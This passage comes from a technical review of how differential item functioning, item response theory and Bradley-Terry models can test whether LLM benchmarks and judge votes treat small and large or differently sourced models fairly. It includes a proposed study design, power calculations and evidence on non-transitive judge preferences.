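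Choosing anchors is circular, since finding items without DIF requires a fair measure of ability, and getting that measure requires items without DIF. Researchers address this with *purification*. They start with every item, flag those that seem to have DIF, re-estimate ability without letting the flagged items distort it, and retest. Briggs describes the program lordif, which gives each flagged item separate parameters for each group and uses the unflagged items as anchors. It repeats this until two rounds in a row flag the same items or it reaches a set limit.

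Purification can't help if every item favours the same group by the same amount, just as a bonus shared by all eight MT-Bench categories couldn't be detected from votes alone. If most items are biased, the few fair ones may appear to be the biased ones. The only remedy is to match on a measure from outside the test, which must also be fair.

### DIF in ordinary model benchmarks

Most DIF research is about people, but researchers have begun to apply the method to language models. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues use it to compare people with chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. Two larger studies look only at models.

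Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between five model families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They used right-or-wrong answers from five benchmarks, each taken by between 1,823 and 5,000 models. Many of these models are modified versions uploaded by individuals or companies, so Zheng and Yang divided the uploaders into halves. They used the models in one half to find the questions with the least DIF, ranked the models in the other half on those questions, and then repeated this with the halves swapped. No model's answers therefore helped to choose the questions used to rank it.

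They kept half of the questions, preserving each benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty. The overall rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that is 1 when they are identical, was between 0.90 and 0.95.

The results differed for near ties, pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point of each other. Since any shorter test will reverse the order of some near ties, Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random sets of questions with the same length and mix.

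| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Pairs reversed with low-DIF questions | Pairs reversed with random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, removing the high-DIF half of the questions reversed the order of nearly tied models more often than removing a random half did, by 17 to 29 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, it reversed 47% of these pairs, so the order of two nearly tied models on the full benchmark barely predicts their order on the low-DIF half. WinoGrande showed no such effect, though removing a random half of its questions reversed more than a third of near ties.

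Differences between families explain only part of this. Near-tied models from the same family also reversed order about 10 points more often than they did with random questions, which leaves 7 to 18 points specific to pairs from different families. No family gained or lost consistently across the benchmarks. It is also unclear why particular questions favour particular families. Zheng and Yang had two language models label 250 high-DIF questions and 250 similar questions without high DIF, and found no broad type of content that reliably separated the two sets.

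Dhar and colleagues looked for DIF between languages in MGSM, the translated maths problems described earlier, and Global MMLU, a translated set of general-knowledge questions. The "groups" are the language versions of each test, all answered by the same models. A model may really be weaker in Swahili than in English, so they used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors. They then checked whether each remaining question was harder or easier than in English by more than the overall difference between the languages.

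On average, 48% of the tested MGSM questions and 32% of the tested MMLU questions had significant DIF. The figures varied a lot by language, reaching 69% for Swahili on MMLU. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift would change a model's chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points if that chance started at 50%. These results depend on the anchors, which came from the same data. Stable rankings make them reasonable candidates but don't prove that they are free of DIF.

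The two studies show that questions can favour one group of models over another even when the overall rankings agree. Neither study grouped models by size or used preferences, so they do not show that this happens between small and large models or when judges choose between answers.

Studies that group models by size usually compare their average scores. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), for example, sorted models into small, medium and large, and found no statistically significant gain from medium to large in any of three categories of language benchmark. Comparing averages measures impact but can't rule out DIF, because averages can be almost equal while the groups differ at every level of ability, as in the 62-to-58 example above. No published study appears to have tested for DIF between models of different sizes.

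### Bias or a missing ability?

Critics of these methods argue that what looks like DIF is often an ability that the researcher left out. Suppose success on a question depends on two abilities:

log-odds of success = general ability + 0.5 × coding ability − difficulty

If large models are one unit better at coding than small models with the same general ability, matching on general ability alone will leave a gap of about 0.5 in log-odds, which is large enough to put the question in class B. But the question works the same way for all models, and it doesn't need fixing if the benchmark is meant to cover coding.

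Zheng and Yang acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by adjusting for many abilities at once. They chose the number of dimensions by how well it predicted held-out answers, and it ranged from 8 to 128 depending on the benchmark. They accept that some ability differences may remain. With 128 dimensions, the adjustment may also remove real DIF along with ability, because some dimensions may represent response patterns specific to one model family.

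An extra dimension isn't necessarily an ability that anyone cares about. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard questions. Two versions of a Mistral model differed by only 17 correct answers overall, but on a task about humorous misspellings of names, one was about 30 points better when the correct answer was A, while the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

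Luo and colleagues estimated how much patterns of this kind contributed to each model's score. When they left out the estimated contribution, another pair of models that differed by only 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking. A statistician could remove the DIF from the analysis by adding a "tendency to do well when the answer is A" to the list of abilities, but most people would still want to know about that tendency.

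DIF statistics can't distinguish a bias from a neglected skill, as critics say. This is also true of tests for people, which is why test developers have experts review flagged questions instead of deleting them automatically.

### Can item response theory cope with language models?

The estimates themselves may also be poor. Psychologists developed the usual software for tests with many people and relatively few questions, whereas benchmarks often have thousands of questions and far fewer models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated benchmark results to compare the estimates with the true values. They based the simulations on six real benchmarks and tested four estimation methods under 18,000 conditions. The traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes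 gave unreliable rankings and item estimates, particularly with few models or with abilities that didn't follow a bell curve.

Both conditions are likely in a study of model size. Open models come in a limited number of sizes, and a pool of very small and very large models may well have abilities clustered at two levels.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, is more optimistic about item response models. It describes them as surprisingly effective for AI evaluation and reports that the simpler ones fit benchmark data well. This is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' results, because an item response model can predict most answers correctly and still misestimate the difficulty of individual questions. DIF analysis depends on those estimates. The chapter also lists pairwise preferences among the types of data to which researchers still need to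 extend these methods.

The doubts affect the two benchmark studies differently. Dhar and colleagues had only about 100 models. They tested difficulty alone, partly because their estimates of discrimination varied so much between languages that they couldn't find suitable anchors for it. Zheng and Yang had thousands of models and checked their results with a second estimate of ability. The same four benchmarks still showed excess reversals, but the range fell from 17–29 points to 7.5–23 points.

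The Mantel-Haenszel method avoids the estimation problems of item response theory, but not the shortage of models. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) discusses ETS's minimum sample sizes for DIF analysis. The translation study described earlier had only seven or eight models in each size band. If the worked example had eight small and eight large models instead of 100 of each, with similar win rates, the standard error would rise from 0.30 to about 1.1. An odds ratio of 2.43 could then easily arise by chance, and a prompt would need a ratio above 8 for its DIF to be statistically significant.

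## Testing for differences by model size in pairwise votes

A researcher can look for differential item functioning (DIF) in votes by treating each prompt as an item, each candidate model as a test-taker and each size band as a group. The judge's role is like that of an examiner marking essays.

Votes differ from exam marks because a pupil gets a sum right or wrong alone, while a model wins or loses against another model, which may come from the other size band. Let q be how good a model is, and let d be the bonus that judges give its size band on a particular prompt, beyond what its quality deserves. Then

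log-odds that model i beats model j = (qᵢ − qⱼ) + (dᵢ − dⱼ)

Both models in a battle answer the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty cancels out. If both are in the same size band, the bonus cancels out too, so DIF of this kind affects only battles between a small model and a large one. Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena, has a mode that deliberately sets up such battles. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes, 8% of which came from this mode. Some of the site's random pairings probably cross size bands too.

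### Why votes can't reveal a uniform bonus

Suppose a judge adds the same constant, c, to the appeal of every small model's answers on every prompt. The log-odds that model i beats model j are then:

- qᵢ − qⱼ if both models are small, because c cancels
- qᵢ − qⱼ if both models are large
- qᵢ − qⱼ + c if model i is small and model j is large

Suppose instead that the judge is fair and every small model really is better by c. The three formulas do not change, so any set of votes is equally probable under both explanations. No statistical method can therefore tell the explanations apart using the votes alone, however many there are.

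The table gives three explanations of the same votes among two small models, A and B, and two large ones, C and D.

| Explanation | Quality of A (small) | Quality of B (small) | Quality of C (large) | Quality of D (large) | Bonus for small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair judge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Judge favours small models | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Judge favours large models | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

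In every row, B and C each win half of their battles against each other, C beats A 62% of the time, and D beats A 73% of the time. But a fair judge would prefer C to B 60% of the time if the second row is true, and B to C 60% of the time if the third row is true. The gap between A and B is 0.5 in every row. A uniform bonus therefore matters to someone deciding whether a large model is worth the extra cost, but not to someone choosing between two small models to run on a laptop.

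The problem extends beyond two size bands. The Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate its own strength, which includes any bonus that depends only on the candidate, such as one that rises steadily with parameter count.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation*, derive the same result for ordinary tests. An anchor, here a prompt assumed to be fair, would resolve the ambiguity, but a badly chosen one gives a wrong answer that fits the data just as well as the right one. In their numerical example, applied to votes, small models get bonuses of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 on five prompts. A researcher who assumes that the fifth prompt is fair will overestimate small models' ability by 0.8 and conclude that judges penalise them by 0.8 on each of the first three prompts and by 0.2 on the fourth, although the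 predicted votes stay the same.

One solution is to choose the explanation with the smallest total bias across the five prompts. This sets the median bonus to zero, which gives the right answer here because most of the prompts are fair. According to *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023), finding DIF without known anchors is an ill-posed problem unless researchers add an assumption of this kind, and it is reasonable to assume that few items have DIF.

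Assuming that the median bonus is zero may be reasonable for a school test, where only an occasional question is biased, but it is doubtful for votes. If judges like tidy formatting and large models supply more of it, large models will get a bonus on most prompts. The median bonus then isn't zero, and the method would treat the usual amount of bias as no bias. Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers with more bold text tended to win in all 14 subjects they examined, from cookery to law.

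### What votes can reveal

Votes show whether the gap between small and large models changes from one kind of prompt to another. Suppose small models win 45% of their battles against large models on coding prompts and 55% on requests for advice. In log-odds, these are −0.2 and +0.2, a difference of 0.4. A uniform bonus for small models would raise both log-odds by the same amount, so the difference would still be 0.4.

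Wallin and Huang describe this approach for pairs of test items and credit it to a 2015 paper by Bechger and Maris. They point out that a difference shows only that the two items don't behave alike, not which one is unfair. With votes, both kinds of prompt might be fair, since large models may simply be better at coding. And even if the gap is the same on every kind of prompt, judges may still be favoring one size band equally on all of them.

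Votes can also reveal differences between judges. If one judge gives small models a bonus of 0.1 and another gives them 0.5, the second judge will choose small models more often in the same battles. The votes show the difference of 0.4 but not the size of either bonus.

In *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2009) developed a formal test for differences between groups of judges. They asked 192 people to compare the attractiveness of six contestants from a German television modelling show, two at a time. Their program fits one Bradley-Terry model to all the judges, then checks whether their departures from it vary systematically with characteristics such as age or gender. If they do, it splits the judges into two groups and repeats the process in each. It first split the 192 judges at age 52 and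 ended with four groups, each with its own estimated strengths for the contestants.

The test works because everyone judged the same six contestants. An equivalent test for candidates is impossible because it would require the same model to be small in some battles and large in others.

### Letting the effect of style vary with size

Researchers who have the text of the answers as well as the votes can ask whether style counts for more among large models. They need to add one term to the Bradley-Terry model for style and another for how its effect changes with size:

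logit P(i beats j) = θᵢ − θⱼ + (β + γm)(xᵢ − xⱼ)

"Logit" means log-odds. The amount of style in each answer is x, which could be the number of headings or a score that combines several features. The pair's size, m, is the average of the logarithms of the two models' sizes, so that the equation makes the same prediction whichever model comes first. The effect of one extra unit of style is β when m is zero, and it changes by γ for each unit of m.

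Suppose m is zero for two 8B models and one for two 80B models, and that β and γ are both 0.25. Between the two 8B models, the slope for style is 0.25, so the answer with one more unit of style wins 56% of the time if the models are otherwise equal. Between the two 80B models, the slope is 0.50, and that answer wins 62% of the time. Between an 8B model and an 80B model, the answer with one more unit of style wins about 59% of the time.

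A uniform bonus for one band doesn't affect this estimate. The bonus is the same for every answer a model gives, so it becomes part of θ, whereas style varies from answer to answer.

The regression can even account for some of a uniform bonus. If large models' answers average 0.8 units more style than small models' and the slope is 0.50, style adds 0.4 to the large models' log-odds of winning against small ones. However, the effect of any unmeasured feature remains in θ. This advantage also may not be undeserved, since better models may write clearer answers. Zilinskas and colleagues say they can't determine from their data how much style sways voters independently of content and how much it reflects better answers.

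A positive γ would also be easy to misread. A judge might always value a unit of style at 0.5 in log-odds. If two large models are equally correct on every prompt, the one with an extra unit of style wins 62% of the time. Two small models might also differ by one unit of style and be equally good overall, but get different prompts right. If the more stylish one is ahead by 1.8 log-odds in substance on half the prompts, it wins 91% of the time on those. If it is behind by 1.8 on the other half, it wins 21% of the time there, for an average of 56%.

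A regression that left out correctness would give a slope of about 0.25 for the small models and 0.50 for the large ones, as in the earlier example, even though the judge applied the same rule to both. To find out whether judges treat the two size bands differently, researchers have to measure each answer's correctness or hold it constant.

The closest published result is in the opposite direction. Zilinskas and colleagues divided their models into three tiers by rating and estimated the effect of formatting in each. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 20% higher odds of winning in the bottom tier and 14% higher odds in the top tier. Between otherwise equal models, such an answer would win about 55% and 53% of the time, respectively. But headers had a slightly larger effect in the top tier than in the bottom one. The tiers also come from the votes themselves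 and mix models of different sizes, so this is weak evidence about size.

### Finding small and large models of equal ability

Testing for DIF requires small and large models of equal ability, but large models are usually better. If the small models in a study score between 30% and 55% on an accuracy test and the large ones between 50% and 85%, only those between 50% and 55% can be matched. The others would contribute nothing to a Mantel-Haenszel test, because no stratum outside that range contains both sizes. A regression would produce an estimate, but that estimate would depend on extrapolation.

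Close matches are uncommon even when model size is ignored. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined pairs of Arena models with at least 200 non-tied votes. The winner took at least 82% of the votes in half of these pairs, and only 17.6% of pairs were within ten points of an even split.

In the style regression, too, an apparent effect of size might really be an effect of ability, because the two overlap. The researcher should therefore let the style slope vary with both. This makes the standard error of γ about 2.3 times as large if size and ability have a correlation of 0.9 across pairs of models, but only 15% larger if the correlation is 0.5.

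Researchers can weaken the correlation between model size and release date by including older large models and newer small ones. Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B are an obvious pair, because the smaller model ranks higher on Arena-Hard. But Meta trained them at different times and in different ways, so a voter who prefers the 8B model's answers may be responding to a newer writing style. The study therefore also needs older small models and newer large ones to separate the effect of size from the effect of age.

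*Distilled models*, which are small models trained on a larger model's answers, can also help because they tend to pick up the larger model's style. If voters prefer large models to ordinary small models, but not to distilled models that are as accurate as the ordinary ones, style is a likely explanation.

Another option is to compare different sizes within one family. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) uses a public set of about 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. It labels 49 pairs of models as coming from the same company and generation but differing in size, such as the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. These pairs aren't matched on ability, because the larger model is normally better. The labels for 13 of the models were judgment calls, for instance because the company hadn't said where the model belonged in its range.

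The most direct remedy is to match models on an accuracy test that doesn't depend on votes and is fair to both size bands. For example, a multiple-choice test that marks correct answers wrong because of their format could underrate small models that follow instructions badly.

Even if a test is fair, noise in its scores can make a fair judge seem to favour large models. Suppose small models average 50% and large ones 70%, and a fifth of the variation in scores within each size band is noise. A small model that scores 60% was probably lucky, and the best estimate of its true accuracy is 58%. A large model with the same score was probably unlucky, and the best estimate is 62%. The large model is therefore four points more accurate on average, so a fair judge would favour it more often. A longer test reduces the problem.

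Outside labels could also show whether a judge's margin of preference means the same thing for small and large models. Sood proposes using a small set of trusted labels to learn how often the answer a cheap judge prefers by a given margin is better, and letting that relationship vary with features such as topic. Model size could be one of those features. But this tests prediction, which can differ by model size even when measurement invariance holds.

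### A study design

A study of this question would first define its terms. In the design below, pairwise votes are meant to measure correctness and completeness, and size means parameter count.

The researchers would choose 24 models from four families, with three sizes per family and an older and a newer generation of each size. This gives eight models in each size band and separates the effect of size from that of age. Few families offer all six combinations, so some substitutions would be necessary.

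Each model has to face opponents from its own size band and from the others. Ameli and colleagues assume that a chain of comparisons connects every pair of models, since otherwise the votes can't place them on one scale. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) describes a stricter condition from earlier work, under which each group must beat the other at least once, however the models are divided into two groups. If the large models won every battle against the small ones, the estimated gap between the bands would be infinite, so contests between bands must be close enough for both sides to win some.

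Half of the prompts would serve as anchors, with answers that an expert or a program can check. The researchers would grade every answer before any judge sees it, then select battles between models in different size bands where both answers are fully correct. A judge who cared only about correctness would split these votes evenly. If the large models won 58% of them, their bonus beyond correctness would be about 0.32 in log-odds. The votes alone could not reveal this bonus, because they don't establish that the answers are equally correct. The bonus might still be deserved, for example if the large models explained their answers better, so reviewers would have to read a sample.

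Grading will miss some differences, and a few unfair prompts may end up among the anchors. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) shows how to check for this by simulating data in which a known share of the prompts have DIF, selecting 40 anchors by each of several methods, and counting how many of the 40 are bad. When the simulation resembled the study's real data, the number of bad anchors rose with the share of prompts that had DIF. The method could still separate good prompts from bad, but fewer good prompts were left to fill the 40 places.

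The other half would be open-ended prompts like those on Arena, because people may vote differently when a question has no single right answer.

Next, the researchers would edit some of the answers. They would add headings and a friendlier tone to one version of an answer without changing its claims, and add a factual error to another version without changing its style. They would use the same instructions for both size bands, and someone who doesn't know which models wrote the answers would confirm that each edit changed only what it was supposed to. Judges would compare the original with each edited version. They would also compare a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one, to test whether style can outweigh an error.

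Edits also reduce the need for models of equal ability. Both versions come from the same model, so its strength and any bonus for its size cancel out. Because the restyled answer makes exactly the same claims as the original, differences in correctness can't dilute the effect of style the way they did in the example with two small models. Zilinskas and colleagues say that only an experiment that changes presentation but not content could separate the two explanations of their results.

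Edited answers are artificial, and a style effect measured between two versions of one answer may shrink when the answers also differ in substance, so it is worth analysing ordinary battles as well. Finding that style matters more for large models in both kinds of battle would be much more convincing than finding it in only one.

Several judges, including people, should see every comparison, because one judge's habits may not be typical. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges on three benchmarks and found that a judge's rank could shift by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. All 21 showed very little bias toward long answers, in contrast to work from 2023, so findings about older judges may not apply to newer ones. Each model judge should see every pair in both orders. People might remember the first viewing, so researchers can show them each pair only once, in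 a random order.

The analysis would fit a series of *nested models*, each containing everything in the one before it.

| Step | What the step adds | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A strength for each candidate and an effect of answer order | Nothing yet; this is the starting point |
| 2 | Style and graded correctness | Whether each affects the votes |
| 3 | Different gaps between bands for different kinds of prompt | Whether the bands' relative standing depends on the prompt |
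| 4 | Effects of style and correctness that change with model size | Whether judges weigh them differently in small and large models |
| 5 | A separate version of step 4 for each judge | Whether the judges agree |

At each step, the researchers would check whether the additions improved predictions on votes they had set aside, because statistical significance isn't enough with so much data. When Zilinskas and colleagues added ten combinations of formatting features to their model, the fit improved significantly (p < 0.001), but the model classified no more votes correctly.

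### How many votes and models

Before collecting any votes, the researchers should decide how large a difference between bands would matter. Suppose they choose a margin of five percentage points for the effect of a style edit. They would conclude that style works equally in both bands only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points.

With 1,000 votes per band and win rates near 50%, each band's win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The standard error of the difference between them is

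√(0.25/1000 + 0.25/1000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

That gives the study a 78% chance of finding a statistically significant gap if the true difference is large, with the restyled answer winning 56% of the time in one band and 62% in the other.

Showing that the bands are alike is harder. The usual equivalence test uses a 90% confidence interval, which here extends about 3.7 points either side of the estimate. An observed difference of one point would give an interval from −2.7 to 4.7, which is inside the margin. A difference of three points would give an interval from −0.7 to 6.7, which would establish neither a difference nor equivalence. Even if the true difference were zero, a test with 1,000 votes per band would show equivalence only about 45% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 2,200 votes per band.

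Lee warns that failing to find a difference between two models does not prove they are equal, and the same is true of two size bands. By Lee's formula, a study needs 731 decisive votes for a 90% chance of detecting that one model wins 56% of the time instead of 50%. To have the same chance of detecting a six-point difference between two bands, it needs about 1,460 decisive votes in each band, four times as many in total, because both win rates have to be estimated.

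These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that every vote is independent. If 20 judges vote on each prompt and votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.05, then 1,000 votes contain as much information as 513 independent ones, and the standard error of the difference rises from 2.2 to 3.1 points. Spreading the same number of votes over more prompts would reduce this error.

Extra votes can't make up for having too few models. If the effect of the style edit varies between models within a band with a standard deviation of five points, eight models per band would give a standard error of at least 2.5 points for the difference between bands. This limit applies when generalising beyond those 16 models, even with unlimited votes. A 90% confidence interval would extend more than four points either side of the estimate, so the test would be unlikely to show equivalence within five points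 even if the true difference were near zero.

### Existing studies and data

No published study appears to have used this design, or even a simpler DIF test of pairwise votes across size bands. Zheng and Yang used the closest method, but they compared model families on right-or-wrong questions. They also ran a check that would be useful in a study of votes. A set of low-DIF questions might reverse the order of more near ties just because it distinguishes less well between good and bad models, so they repeated the comparison with random sets matched on how well they distinguish between models. On four of the five benchmarks, the low-DIF sets still produced between 14 and 24 percentage points more reversals than the random sets.

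Some studies vary model size but answer other questions. *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (2026) had about 20 people talk to a robot running models with 4, 8 or 30 billion parameters, and found no clear overall preference for the largest. The models may have been equally good at short social conversations, or the participants may have missed real differences, and we can't tell which from their ratings.

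Li found that larger Qwen2.5 models agreed more often with a set of reference preferences. Those models were scoring existing answers, so the result concerns their ability to recognise good answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, to study the effect of size while changing little else, but it also varies the judge rather than the candidates.

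Researchers could fit the size-by-style regression to the open models in either of two public datasets, without collecting new votes. One is the French data. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* also uses the other, a set of 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 that covers 53 models and includes the text of both answers. Grading the answers to checkable prompts would be the most useful addition, because it would show whether an apparent change in the effect of style remains after accounting for correctness.

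## Whether one rating scale can hold small and large models

Ranking a 3-billion-parameter model and a 400-billion-parameter model on one leaderboard assumes that a single strength score for each model can predict every comparison. If so, the gap between two models doesn't depend on which opponents they faced, voters' overall preferences are never circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and a single quality is enough to explain the votes. Researchers have tested all three implications, though mostly without separating models by size.

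### Equal gaps, unequal win rates

Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every candidate with one baseline, and win rates bunch together near 0% and 100%. The table gives Bradley-Terry predictions for four invented models against two baselines, with strengths of 0 and −3.5.

| Model | Strength | Win rate against the stronger baseline | Win rate against the weaker baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
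| A | −4 | 1.8% | 38% |
| B | −3 | 4.7% | 62% |
| C | −0.5 | 38% | 95% |
| D | 0.5 | 62% | 98% |

B is one unit stronger than A, and D is one unit stronger than C. Against the stronger baseline, the first gap looks like 3 percentage points and the second like 24. Against the weaker baseline, the two figures are reversed.

On AlpacaEval, also, the same gap in log-odds can correspond to different gaps in win rate. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) lists win rates against GPT-4 Turbo of 5.8% for Vicuna-13B, 14.7% for Mistral-7B, 26.5% for Qwen1.5-72B and 51.3% for GPT-4o. Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B are 9 points apart, while Qwen1.5-72B and GPT-4o are 25 points apart, but both gaps are about 1.0 in log-odds.

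Converting win rates to log-odds makes the gaps comparable, but it can't restore lost precision. With 750 prompts against the stronger baseline, the gap between C and D would be nearly ten standard errors, and the gap between A and B only about three. A benchmark with a strong baseline is therefore worse at distinguishing weak models, even if its judge treats every model alike.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of baseline affects model rankings. They had five judge models compare every pair of answers from 22 models to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, about 866,000 comparisons in all. They then ranked the models using only comparisons with a single baseline model, and checked whether that ranking matched the one from all pairs.

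The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the agreement (Kendall's tau) was 0.96 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, from the middle of the pool, and 0.82 when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the baseline, those prompts didn't help rank the others. The choice of baseline also changed the agreement with Arena's human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while switching from the worst of the five judges to the best changed it by 0.18.

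Even with a good baseline, many prompts don't help to separate two models. A prompt helps only if the models get different results against the baseline, which happened 61% of the time with the most informative baseline and 45% of the time with o3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model does better on 55% of the prompts that separate the two, a benchmark would need between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Arena-Hard has 750 prompts.

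They recommend a baseline similar in ability to the models under test, but no single baseline can match both a 3B model and a leading one. Parameter count is also a poor guide to choosing a baseline. Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, but it was among the weakest of the 22 models and one of the worst baselines.

### Preferences that run in circles

A more serious problem would arise if model A usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A. C would then rank first if A were the baseline, A if B were, and B if C were. No set of strengths can reproduce these results, because they aren't *transitive*. If they were, preferring A to B and B to C would mean also preferring A to C.

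Xu and colleagues looked for violations of transitivity among 20 models on the AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the results were averaged. An averaged preference between 47.5% and 52.5% was treated as a tie. They counted it as a violation if a judge preferred A to B but rated both as tied with C. They also repeated the count without the tie rule, which leaves almost only cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

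| Models compared | Judge | Prompts with a violation, ties included | Prompts with a violation, no tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart in ability) | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (close in ability) | GPT-4 Turbo | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.9% | 2.0% |

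These rates are low compared with the 25% that a judge picking at random would produce. They are lowest for models that differ a lot in ability, as small and large models on the same leaderboard usually do. For the first group in the table, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences formed a circle on only 2 of 805 prompts.

Many of the violations come from answer order. For the group of close models, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same three verdicts in both orders on 217 prompts, and only one of those prompts had a violation. The other 588 prompts had 67 violations.

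Other judges had higher violation rates in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. A low average can also hide individual documents with many circles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports average rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for four judges, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circle. On the worst document, 30% of the possible groups of three formed a circle. Removing the circles barely improved the overall rankings, because most documents had few or none.

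A poor judge can still have a low violation rate. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would have perfectly transitive preferences. Xu and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why GPT-3.5 Turbo produced few full cycles. After they averaged out its bias toward one position, other fixed biases, such as a bias toward longer answers, may have determined its verdicts.

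When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over all the prompts, they found no cycles among the 20 models, but the rankings changed with the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank under all 20 baselines, and on average two baselines gave the same rank to 61% of the models. These figures make the rankings look less stable than they are, because two neighbouring models that swap places both count as having moved.

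To fix this, they compared every model with every other in a *round-robin* and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the outcomes. They then compared the results with Arena's human ranking, and their correlations imply the following counts for the 190 pairs of models.

| Method | Pairs in the opposite order to Arena's, no length adjustment | Pairs in the opposite order, with length adjustment |
|---|---|---|
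| One baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Round-robin | 30 | 13 |

The round-robin fixed four or five pairs, while adjusting for answer length fixed 17 or 18. The length adjustment has an advantage here because the Arena ranking used in this comparison already included a style adjustment. Even so, relying on one baseline seems to have caused fewer errors than ignoring length.

A full round-robin requires many comparisons, so Xu and colleagues also tried a tournament that matches each new model with a few opponents close to its estimated strength. It produced nearly the same rankings as the round-robin. It should also suit a mix of small and large models, because weak models would no longer be compared only with a strong baseline that nearly always beats them.

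### Different sizes of the same model

Strengths can also predict the right winner but the wrong margin. The Llama 2 battles described earlier were too few to test this, but Llama 3 has many more. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports that Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 non-tied battles. The two models' results against shared opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3%.

The study adds a multiplier, k, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

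log-odds that model i beats model j = k × (θᵢ − θⱼ)

When k is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. For pairs of different sizes from the same company and generation, k was 1.26 (95% interval 1.14 to 1.34), which raises a predicted win rate of 60% to about 62.5%. In a separate check on unrelated models, the margins were almost exactly what Bradley-Terry predicts.

The proposed explanation comes from the theory of choice. Two Llama 3 models have similar habits, so a voter's dislike of those habits doesn't favor either model, and the few real differences between them decide the vote. When a Llama 3 model is compared with a model from another company, the voter's tastes matter more, which pushes the result closer to an even split.

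Comparing sizes within one family, a common way to hold training roughly constant, therefore gives a larger gap than comparing the same models through outside opponents. Neither figure is wrong. The 64.7% figure is the right one for choosing between the two Llamas, but it should not be combined with gaps between unrelated models as though they had the same units.

The effect appears to come more from similarity than from size. Different versions of one model had a multiplier of 1.37, higher than for different sizes, and other pairs from the same company had a multiplier of 1.12. The effect also depends on how researchers treat ties, which are more common between related models. If each tie counts as half a win, as on Arena, the multiplier for different sizes falls to 1.10.

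### How many qualities do judges score?

Giving each model a single strength score could also fail because judges care about several qualities and models are good at different ones. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) investigated this on Arena-Hard in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They asked four judge models to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict.

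Most of the criteria produced nearly the same ranking of models, with correlations above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues call this a collapse, meaning that the judges can't tell the criteria apart. They also checked how well the five ratings predicted the overall verdict on each answer.

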